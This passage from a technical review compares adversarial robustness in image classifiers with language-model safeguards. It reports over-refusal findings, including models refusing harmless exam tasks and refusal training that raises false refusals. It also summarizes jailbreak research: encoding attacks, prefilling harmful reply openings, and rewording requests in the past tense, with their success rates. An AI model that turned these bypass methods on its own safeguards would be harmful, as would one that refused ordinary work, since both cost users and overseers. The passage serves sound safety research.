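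Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with L2 perturbations and ten with L∞. On ImageNet-9, which has objects pasted onto new backgrounds, they compared accuracy on backgrounds taken from the same class with accuracy on random ones. The gap was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the L2 networks and five of the L∞ networks. One L2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy to the random backgrounds, against 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show land birds over land or water birds over water, the gap was larger for all ten L2 networks and six of the L∞ networks. Five or six out of ten is about what we would expect if L∞ training made no difference, although the gaps tended to grow with the perturbation budget.

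The robust networks also kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did. On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, both kinds of network kept about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds, which ObjectNet changes and ImageNet-C leaves in place. This is weaker evidence than the results with pasted backgrounds, because ObjectNet also changes viewpoints and rotations. Ordinary classifiers with low ImageNet accuracy may also keep a smaller share on ObjectNet, which a comparison with the fitted line of Taori and colleagues would take into account.

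A spurious feature can raise the robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, giving most images in five classes a red tint and most in the other five a green one. The more closely the tint followed the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images were tinted in the same way.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that L∞ perturbations sometimes have the opposite effect. They trained a linear classifier on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature, perturbed the data to attack this classifier, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then tested both classifiers on data where the spurious feature was no longer informative. When the spurious feature had matched the label only moderately often in training, L∞ perturbations raised accuracy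 under a broad range of conditions. When it had matched almost always, they raised accuracy if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one, and lowered it if the spurious feature separated them more clearly. L2 perturbations did not consistently raise accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training on the same artificial data gave similar results.

In both papers, the outcome depends on the norm and on which feature is easier to defend. Lp training should therefore do the most harm when the feature that is easier to defend changes in deployment. It is hard to say how often this happens with real photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how clearly a real feature separates the classes.

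### Fine detail and gradual changes

Spatial frequency helps explain why Lp training improves accuracy under some large changes and reduces it under others. The low frequencies of an image are its broad, gradual variations in brightness, and the high frequencies are variations from one pixel to the next. Random noise has a lot of high-frequency content, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the low frequencies.

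Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added noise of a fixed size but varying frequency to images. An ordinary network was more robust than an adversarially trained one to low-frequency noise, but less robust to high-frequency noise. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), Tsuzuku and Sato also found a similar pattern in 2019. The pattern extends to more realistic corruptions, where adversarial training improves robustness to noise and many kinds of blur but reduces robustness to fog and low contrast.

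Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by placing a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network. The filter alone made the network more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and contrast changes, so adversarial training seems to work partly like such a filter. A likely reason is that fine detail in photographs involves small differences in brightness, which an attacker can overwrite with small changes to each pixel. The network then has to rely on broader variations, which fog disturbs.

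This trade is less attractive because ordinary networks already handle fog fairly well. In *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020), an ordinary ResNet-20 correctly labelled 93.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 85.1% of foggy ones and 50.4% of those with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Adversarial training thus improves accuracy on noise, a serious weakness, but lowers it on fog. Such gains and losses may cancel in an average, which could explain why Moayeri and colleagues saw no special effect on ImageNet-C.

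This trade-off isn't inevitable. AutoAugment, a method that trains on images altered by an automatically chosen mix of edits, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions Yin and colleagues tested and did best overall. Frequency explains little about how models handle changes of viewpoint or background, where the choice of features is probably a better explanation.

### Label changes inside the ball

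A norm measures how much the pixels change, which can be a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. For example, a 28 by 28 pixel image might show a light grey "3", with brightness 0.8, on a black background. Filling in about 20 pixels on the left side of the "3" turns it into an "8", at an L2 distance of 0.8 × √20, or about 3.6. Raising the brightness of every pixel by 0.2 leaves it a "3", but the L2 distance is 0.2 × 28, or 5.6. An L2 ball around the original image large enough to contain the brighter "3" also contains the "8", so a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball must mislabel at least one of them.

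Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use the term "invariance-based error" for a prediction that stays the same although the true label has changed. They made small changes to images within the range where certified classifiers provably keep their prediction. People gave the altered images a different label, so the guaranteed prediction was wrong. They also found that defenses against ordinary adversarial changes made classifiers worse on changes that alter the true label. Their theoretical explanation is that standard datasets contain features that predict the label and are hard to disturb, so a classifier can use them to score well while ignoring changes that matter to people.

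The usual budgets for photographs are too small to cause many invariance errors, so these errors don't explain why a classifier trained with a budget of 4/255 fails on new photographs. But they do limit how far researchers can widen the ball in the hope of covering more natural changes.

### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric cause. For each class, they generated images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident of the class. They estimated the number of independent directions in which these images vary. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 brightness values, the estimate was about 3,060. Real photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions by the same measure.

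The images that a network confidently calls a cat therefore extend in almost every direction, so a photograph of a dog is likely to be close to some of them. Most of these images look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between network and human perception exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Across 18 networks, the sets of images tended to have fewer dimensions when Lp robustness was higher, but they still had about 250 in the most robust networks. For a few of the classes with the fewest dimensions in those networks, the generated images began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

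On this account, Lp training shrinks the set of images a model assigns to a class, but the set still includes a vast number of images that don't belong there. Training on broad data doesn't solve the problem either. CLIP does well on many natural distribution shifts, yet the images it matched to a description varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The figure was about the same for a string of meaningless letters.

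The correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that high dimension causes the errors. The 90% confidence threshold also affects the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on test images they label correctly, while ordinary ones often reach 95%. The images that pass the threshold are therefore less typical for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones.

### Attacks of a new kind

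An attacker can search for the places outside the ball where a classifier is weak, so good results on natural shifts would not show that it withstands unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues measured robustness to such attacks with ImageNet-UA, a benchmark on 100 ImageNet classes. Its six attacks, which developers are supposed to leave out of training, are L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG compression code, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise.

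The score for each attack compares a classifier's accuracy, summed over six attack strengths, with the best accuracy the team reached by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as a defense built for that attack. The last column of the table averages the six scores.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ attacks | Mean score against the six attacks |
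|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2, budgets 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Lp training does improve robustness to these attacks. With an L∞ budget of 4 levels, the mean score is three times that of ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered images is less than 3 points lower. But raising the budget from 4 to 16 levels increases the L∞ score by 17 points and lowers the mean score against the other attacks by almost 5. A developer who looked only at the L∞ score would therefore choose the network that does worse on average against the other attacks.

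The best L2 network reached about half the level of purpose-built defenses. L2 training helped substantially against every attack except fog, as expected from the frequency account. AugMix, which uses no adversarial images, raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. L2 training raises the score much more but usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

Results from a later benchmark, OODRobustBench, are more favorable to Lp scores. Li and colleagues used it to test many adversarially trained classifiers under natural shifts and unforeseen attacks. Robustness dropped sharply outside the training conditions, but classifiers that were more robust under those conditions were generally also more robust outside them. This is compatible with the results of Kang and colleagues. When defenses differ widely in quality, the better ones tend to be better under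 all conditions, but a developer who keeps increasing the perturbation budget of a single method can still raise robustness inside the Lp ball while reducing it outside.

### Conflicts between kinds of perturbation

Training against more kinds of attack, the obvious remedy, helped little in Kang and colleagues' tests and sometimes lowered the score. In the last row of the table, training against L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the mean score by only 0.2. A network trained on both L∞ and L1 attacks scored lower than one trained on L1 attacks alone at the same strength. Singh and colleagues also note that training against several norms at once gives worse results on each than training against that norm alone.

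The linear model of Moayeri and colleagues shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose ten features all predict the label equally well, but one has values three times as large as the others. A model could put a weight of 1/3 on the large feature, or a weight of 1/12 on each of the ten. Under L∞ attack, the penalty is 0.33 for the first choice and 0.83 for the second. Under L1 attack, the penalties are 0.33 and 0.08. The first choice is better against L∞ attacks and the second is better against L1 attacks, so robustness to both requires a compromise.

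Tramèr and Boneh studied these trade-offs in theory and in experiments in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so their classifiers may be less robust than the published accuracies suggest. This makes the size of the trade-offs in real networks less certain than their existence, and better training methods may reduce them.

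### When robustness must carry over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked under what conditions robustness on a training set of changes S must extend to a larger set T. They treat a network as a feature extractor h followed by a simple classifier. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

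V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

If Loss(S) and Loss(T) are the network's expected worst-case losses on the two sets, then

Loss(T) − Loss(S) ≤ c · V(h, T)

where c depends on how steeply the loss and the final classifier can change. The developer doesn't know T, so the bound is useful only if low variation on S ensures low variation on T. Dai and colleagues prove that this holds for a class of linear feature extractors when S and T consist of Lp balls. It doesn't hold in general. If S contains only the original image, the variation on S is zero for every network, while the variation on T can be anything. So the coverage argument has an exception, for networks whose features cannot be steady inside S and change abruptly just outside it.

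To use this, they added a penalty to adversarial training for variation inside S. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with L∞ training at a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Attack inside the training ball | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| L∞ budget raised to 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| Attacker may also shift the positions of pixels | 4.4% | 18.6% |
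| Attacker may also recolor the image | 47.5% | 48.8% |

Before the penalty was added, allowing the attack to shift pixels destroyed nearly all the robustness, whereas allowing it to recolor them did no further damage. Both changes are outside the training ball, so being outside it is a poor guide to how harmful a change will be. The penalty quadrupled accuracy under the shifting attack without reducing accuracy inside the ball, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points.

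Dai and colleagues caution that the bound can be too loose to predict actual losses, and that no proof covers neural networks. They measured 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each type of training and found that variation on larger or different Lp balls stayed below a modest multiple of the variation on S. This is encouraging for moving from one Lp ball to another, but they didn't make the same measurement for shifted pixels.

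### New shapes and new colors

The pattern also appears outside Lp balls. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-50s on photographs, half of them covered with faint colored polygons. People still labelled 93% of the images correctly at the highest polygon opacity tested.

One network was trained only on triangle masks, in one color scheme and at one opacity. Its robustness carried over well to other shapes and to stronger masks. On a ten-class test with hexagons at twice the training opacity, it labelled 87% of images correctly, against 26% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Masks of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons made an ordinary network misclassify 39% and 47% of the images it had labelled correctly, against less than 16% for each of the fine-tuned networks. Rotating the mask made little difference, although the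 rotated mask was a weak attack to begin with.

New colors were much harder. The network trained on one color scheme became more vulnerable under two others. Networks trained on two schemes did better on a third but still lost robustness. Training on random shapes in both color schemes gave the best results on entirely new masks. The masks were fixed patterns, so a search tailored to each image might have found weaknesses in the new shapes as well. Even so, the result would have been hard to predict from any measure of distance between masks. To a person, a triangle in a new color may seem closer to the training masks than a dense pattern of hexagons does.

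### What to expect in another domain

Spatial frequency matters only for inputs such as images and sound, and the conflict between norms depends on measuring changes with Lp norms. The coverage argument and the feature account apply more broadly, to any model trained to behave well on a limited set of inputs, if many different ways of behaving outside that set are consistent with the training.

We should expect such a model's robustness to transfer unevenly. It should extend furthest to new inputs that change the same features as the training attacks, as with triangles and hexagons, and may disappear when new inputs change something that stayed fixed in training, such as color. Accuracy may even fall below that of an undefended model if the defense relies on a cue that the new inputs lack. Further training on the same set may eventually improve the score on that set while reducing accuracy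 on other inputs, and only tests on different kinds of inputs would reveal the loss. Adding new kinds of training examples should help more than adding more of the old kinds, unless the new kinds require conflicting features.

If developers use a rule of similarity that doesn't follow meaning, they should also expect the model to treat cases that differ in meaning alike. A language model's over-refusal may be an example. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that language models have a version of the geometric problem, in which exponentially many meaningless strings lead to any given next word, but they have not measured it.

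The analysis by Dai and colleagues suggests where these predictions could fail. If a model's internal features are nearly the same for all versions of an input, including versions its developers never trained it on, robustness on a narrow set could extend well beyond that set. Large models trained on broad data might have such features for some changes, such as translating or paraphrasing a request.

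## The argument from image classifiers to language-model safeguards

The results on images bear on language models only through an argument by analogy, which has four premises:

1. Training classifiers to withstand changes inside an Lp ball gained them little on most realistic inputs outside it.
2. The main causes were general, and would affect any model trained to behave well on a limited set of inputs.
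3. Developers also fit language-model safeguards to a specified set, namely the requests and attacks they train and test on.
4. Most of the inputs that matter in deployment lie outside that set.

Therefore, a safeguard's success on its specified set is only weak evidence that it will work on other inputs, though it may still work well on them.

Premise 1 would be false if Lp training had usually made both effective and relative robustness positive. It did not do so on new photographs, though some networks gained on both measures on renditions and sketches. The premise therefore holds for most natural shifts, but it is too strong for attacks, because Lp training also helped against unforeseen ones.

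Premise 2 would fail if causes specific to images, such as spatial frequency, explained most of the weak transfer. This would be more likely if models trained on narrow sets of inputs in other domains regularly became robust to other kinds of input. The premise rests more on theory than on experiment, since nearly all the tests used images. In the test on bird recordings, adversarial training did improve performance under natural shift.

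To refute premise 3, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a model to refuse requests about weapons and another to refuse requests about fraud. If both copies then refused the same wide range of harmful requests, the choice of examples would hardly matter, because either set would only have activated a notion of harm that the model already had from pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text.

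Premise 4 would be false if nearly all harmful requests in real conversations closely resembled those in the training set. Checking this on a sample of conversations requires a rule for what counts as a close resemblance, which is hard to define for text.

Measuring many safeguards inside and outside their specified sets would also test the conclusion directly. If safeguards that scored higher inside their sets also tended to score higher outside them, the conclusion would be false regardless of the results for image classifiers. OODRobustBench found a correlation of this kind among adversarially trained classifiers.

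### Matching the parts

| Image classifier | Language-model safeguard | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The Lp ball | The requests and attacks that developers train and test on | The ball has a rule for membership, while the collection is only a list |
| An unaltered image | A plain harmful request | An attack can start from any image, but a jailbreak starts from a harmful request |
| The true label, which must stay fixed | The requirement that output be safe | The label depends on the image, while the requirement is the same for every prompt |
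| Accuracy lost on unaltered images | Over-refusal | Over-refusal happens on harmless requests, which nobody has reason to attack |

Image-classifier research uses the same photographs to measure ordinary and robust accuracy, while testing a safeguard takes two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that it is therefore somewhat unclear how to measure a defended language model's ordinary performance. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, ran into the same difficulty in training. A harmless request should get an answer with or without an attack, so it gives adversarial training nothing to correct. Fine-tuning on harmful requests alone soon produces a model that refuses everything, so they had to mix in harmless ones.

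The last row of the table is the loosest match. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Because the models differ in much besides their safeguards, these results don't show that refusal training has no drawbacks. Finding any drawbacks would require comparing the same model with and without a safeguard, as relative robustness does.

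### No distance and no bound

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why vision researchers needed to confine attacks to an Lp ball around the original image, a constraint language researchers mostly do without. The right label depends on the image, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier is correct to answer "dog". The ball kept attackers from changing the object. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no reason to keep the prompt close to an original.

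Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker submit any input, and some also let the attacker fine-tune the model. This freedom makes it harder to compare defenses, and even to define an attack. For example, if a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

Threat models for text set different limits on the attacker. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of jailbreaks, considers attackers who see only the model's replies and attackers who also know its parameters, but excludes those who can fine-tune it. Jain and colleagues argue that making an attack invisible has little value when no person checks the prompts, and propose limiting the attacker's computation. Their experiments used attacks that had taken 513,000 model evaluations. They estimate that such attacks require five to six orders of magnitude more computation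 than attacks on images.

The missing bound strengthens premise 4 as it applies to attackers, because no list of training attacks can cover everything they might submit. But searching for attack prompts took a lot of compute, which gave defenders of language models an advantage that defenders of image classifiers never had. Jain and colleagues found that a simple filter against unnatural text caught nearly every attack prompt they tested, and that the search programs of the time struggled to find prompts that were both effective and natural enough to pass. They would have expected a search on images to achieve both aims quickly. They warned that better search methods might remove this advantage.

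### A counterpart of the ball for text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, gave text a specified set with an exact rule for membership. A prompt belongs to it if the prompt is statistically similar to ordinary writing. To measure this, they counted how often each token (a word or a piece of one) follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of token w after token v is

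P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

where C(v, w) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(v) the number of times v occurs. A small correction keeps pairs that never occur from having zero probability. Because the rule uses pairs, this is a bigram model, the simplest useful case of an n-gram model.

A run of eight tokens contains seven pairs, with probabilities P₁ to P₇. Its perplexity is

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

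which is high when the pairs are rare. A prompt is in the set if the perplexity stays below 38,276 as this eight-token window moves along it. The team chose the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

Suppose every pair in a run has a probability of one in a thousand. The perplexity is 1,000, well within the limit. If one of the seven pairs instead has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity rises to about 7,200 and the run still passes. With two such pairs it is about 52,000, and the run fails. A run can therefore pass with an odd word or a typing error, but not with a string of gibberish.

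Unlike an Lp ball, this set has no center. It contains plain harmful requests along with everything else that reads like ordinary text.

Boreiko and colleagues tested ten language models on 300 harmful requests, using five automated attacks. The rule blocked nearly all prompts from the two attacks that search for strings of tokens. When they adapted these attacks to the rule, the stronger one's average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%. On Meta's Llama 2 7B the rate fell from 82% to 63%, but on the newer Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 97% to 96%.

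The adapted attack also removed much of the advantage that Jain and colleagues had seen from filtering. In a test with 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 62% under either the bigram rule or a filter like theirs, compared with 90% without any filter. The bigram rule thus allows fair comparisons between attacks, but the models still fail on inputs it allows. A threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary text reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B to about 25%, but a provider might not accept rejecting that much ordinary text.

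Even the lenient threshold excludes many ordinary inputs, just as the Lp ball excludes sketches. When the team translated the 300 requests, the rule rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 37.7% in French and 29.0% in German, but only 0.3% in the original English and none in Chinese. The translations were harmful requests, but the rule depends only on how common the token pairs are, so it would probably often reject a Finnish speaker's harmless questions too.

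### Deciding what is harmful

Checking an image classifier's output is easy because the image has a known label. For a safeguard, researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide whether an answer is harmful. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), three judges agreed on whether a reply was a refusal in 97.7% of cases for one model and 99.6% for another. They agreed much less on whether a reply was unsafe. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between two of the judges was 0.47 for the first model and 0.21 for the second. Replacing one of these two judges with the other raised the overall share of answers labelled unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%.

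Refusals are easier to count, but an answer that isn't a refusal may be useless to the person who asked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test with 50 harmful requests and 100 attempts at each. Every request got at least one answer without a stock refusal phrase, so a keyword count gives a success rate of 100%, but manual inspection found a rate of about 42%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The judge from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, had an accuracy as low as 45% on one model's answers. Yet Boreiko and colleagues found that HarmBench's judge matched human labels on 92% of 2,000 answers.

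Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. The audit's labelers labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left the hard cases. Judges are therefore better than chance overall, but their errors are concentrated among the answers that determine an attack success rate.

This problem arises even without unfamiliar inputs, because a safeguard's measured success on its own specified set can change by a factor of two or more depending on the judge.

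Rando and colleagues also argue that the same information can take many forms, and that a person can ask for it in parts that look harmless. This is their reply to the view that safeguards have a simpler task than classifiers because a safeguard only has to keep certain information out of all answers, while a classifier must give every label in the right circumstances.

### New attackers and ordinary users

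The inputs in premise 4 come from two groups of people, and the image results support different forecasts for each.

Premise 4 is almost true of attackers by definition, because they look for inputs that the developers missed. As Jain and colleagues point out, an attacker who faces an Lp defense can switch to another type of change. In the relevant image experiments, which tested unforeseen attacks, Lp training helped substantially. But those attacks were of six fixed kinds and limited strength, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can keep trying new kinds until one produces a useful answer.

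Ordinary users, who aren't looking for weaknesses, write in their own words and languages, and some of their harmless questions touch on dangerous subjects. A safeguard can fail by allowing an unusually worded harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The relevant evidence on these failures comes from natural distribution shifts, where Lp training often left classifiers less accurate than ordinary training did. How much these failures matter depends on how often they happen across all conversations, rather than on whether anyone can cause one.

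The evidence for premise 1 is thus stronger for ordinary users, and the evidence for premise 4 is stronger for attackers. A filter that stops new jailbreaks but rejects prompts written in Finnish would confirm the argument for ordinary users but not for attackers, so a single verdict on whether a safeguard "generalizes" would be misleading.

### Broad pretraining

The classifiers in most of the image experiments learned from about a million labelled photographs. In vision, broad training data was the most effective remedy for natural shift, and language models learn from a large part of the written record before anyone adds a safeguard. A model trained this broadly may recognize a harmful request in any wording, in which case the brittleness of narrow training would no longer matter.

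*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on consistency, though for capabilities rather than safeguards. The Google researchers wrote 544 short tasks that most people can solve, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting rule. The tasks form 136 families of four variants, which need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers gave each task to each of 18 models six times.

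The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on all four variants in four runs each, the five averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure.

Part of this drop occurs because sixteen answers offer more chances for error than one. If Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in the same few tasks.

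Testing models on close variants of a task reveals more than repeating the same task. Among the twelve best models, failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the other three in its family. When one of these models made any error in a family, it usually failed on just one variant and solved the other three in every run. Different models often failed on the same variant, and in one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. Even with broad pretraining, then, the best models are not uniformly reliable on tasks that need the same skill.

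But this happens less often in everyday use than the tasks suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, but most requests a safeguard must judge are text. On families without images, the nine best models got all sixteen answers right 83% to 97% of the time. Models are also improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 50% on the strict measure across all families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 74%.

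These results refute the claim that broad pretraining guarantees consistent behavior across close variants, but they don't show that safeguards are equally inconsistent. Deciding whether to refuse may be easier than counting half-hidden objects. It may also be harder, because the boundary of harm is vague and refusal training uses far fewer examples than pretraining. No one searched for inputs that would make these models fail, so the scores provide little evidence of how well the models resist attackers.

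The exam's one direct result on safeguards is that some of Anthropic's models refused a few of its harmless tasks for safety reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its score on the strict measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. Fable 5.2 refused in 0.6% of runs. The refusals came from a few families of tasks, so a user who asked similar questions could be refused repeatedly even if most users never were.

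Similar tests exist for refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found that models sometimes answer one wording of a request and refuse another with the same meaning, and that an overall rate of false refusals can hide this. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) repeated 876 plain harmful requests to four open models under 20 settings that varied the randomness of their answers. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the model switched at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying.

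Some of these changes come from the judge, and many concern requests for copyrighted text, where it is unclear what a model should do. At the least random setting, the share fell to between 5% and 12%. The Lp experiments have no counterpart to this instability, because a classifier normally gives the same photograph the same label every time. The instability means that a safeguard tested once on each request may be unreliable even inside its specified set. Larsen's models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may be steadier. Running those models several times on each request in families of closely related harmful requests would test the objection more directly than any capability exam.

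## Refusal training on requests unlike its training prompts

Nearly every chatbot relies on refusal training, so it is a good place to check whether developers fit safeguards to a limited set of inputs and whether those safeguards fail on other inputs.

The training starts from a pretrained model, which will continue almost any text, including a harmful request with a harmful answer. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs of harmful requests and refusals makes the refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own replies, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no second model. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt x, a safe one y⁺ and a harmful one y⁻, and minimizes

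L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability from a frozen copy made before training, and β controls how closely the model must stay to that copy. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safe reply gains probability relative to the harmful one. The formula includes only training prompts, so the model's behavior on other prompts depends on how far the change generalizes.

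Companies seldom publish their training sets, but the public ones consist mostly of short, direct requests in a single turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) started from two widely used collections of paired replies, one with 43,452 pairs and the other with 49,388. Both were poor guides to safety. In the first, 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe, though less so than the alternative. In the second, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe, because people had rejected them as unhelpful.

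### Skills that safety training doesn't cover

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of why refusals fail, which researchers still use. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in some form, such as an encoding, in which it never learned to refuse. The paper calls this mismatched generalization. It also describes competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict.

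Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 317 new harmful prompts and on 32 drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32, and on over 96% of the prompts overall. The developers had used examples like the 32 to guide their training, so only the form of the requests was new, not the harm. The researchers predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, because a larger model understands more forms of request, which widens the gap between what it understands and what its safety training covers unless that training expands too.

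### The first words of a reply

A model can also learn to refuse without learning much about the harmful answer it is avoiding. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of tests with harmful instructions. The same model without safety training gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 5.4% of the time when they started its replies with "I cannot fulfill". In ordinary text, the thing refused rarely follows such an opening, so pretraining alone had taught the model how to finish a refusal.

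The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

If training makes the first token of a harmful reply a thousand times less likely, the whole reply becomes a thousand times less likely, even if nothing else changes. To test whether safety training works mainly by changing the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues compared models with and without it at each token of a set of harmful answers. The models' probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and were similar for the rest. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies from the safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

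Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People don't write replies that start helping with a crime and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never gets feedback on what it would do after a different opening. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals, the model resisted several kinds of attack better.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports experiments that read a model's activations at inserted tokens of the kind that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The signal of harm there became clearer the further a harmful reply had gone. The model may therefore detect harm throughout a reply but act on it only at the start. This partly supports the view that broad pretraining supplies a general notion of harm, although refusal training had connected that notion to behavior in only a few places.

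### Tense and phrasing

Putting harmful requests into the past tense was once enough to get past many refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests in the past tense, 20 times each. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, and to 88% of the requests in at least one past-tense version, or 65% when a different judge scored the answers. With the same 20 rewordings, the rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. The extra attempts explain part of GPT-4o's increase, but a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time.

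The future tense worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person would be unlikely to predict this difference. As with the colored masks on photographs, how similar the inputs seemed to people was a poor guide to where robustness would carry over.

An older attack, which uses strings of characters found by automated search, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. But rewording requests in the past tense succeeded more often on GPT-4o (88%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (74%).

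Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a remedy by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests, with ordinary conversations mixed into the training data. They then evaluated the model on 50 other requests.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Attack success rate, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

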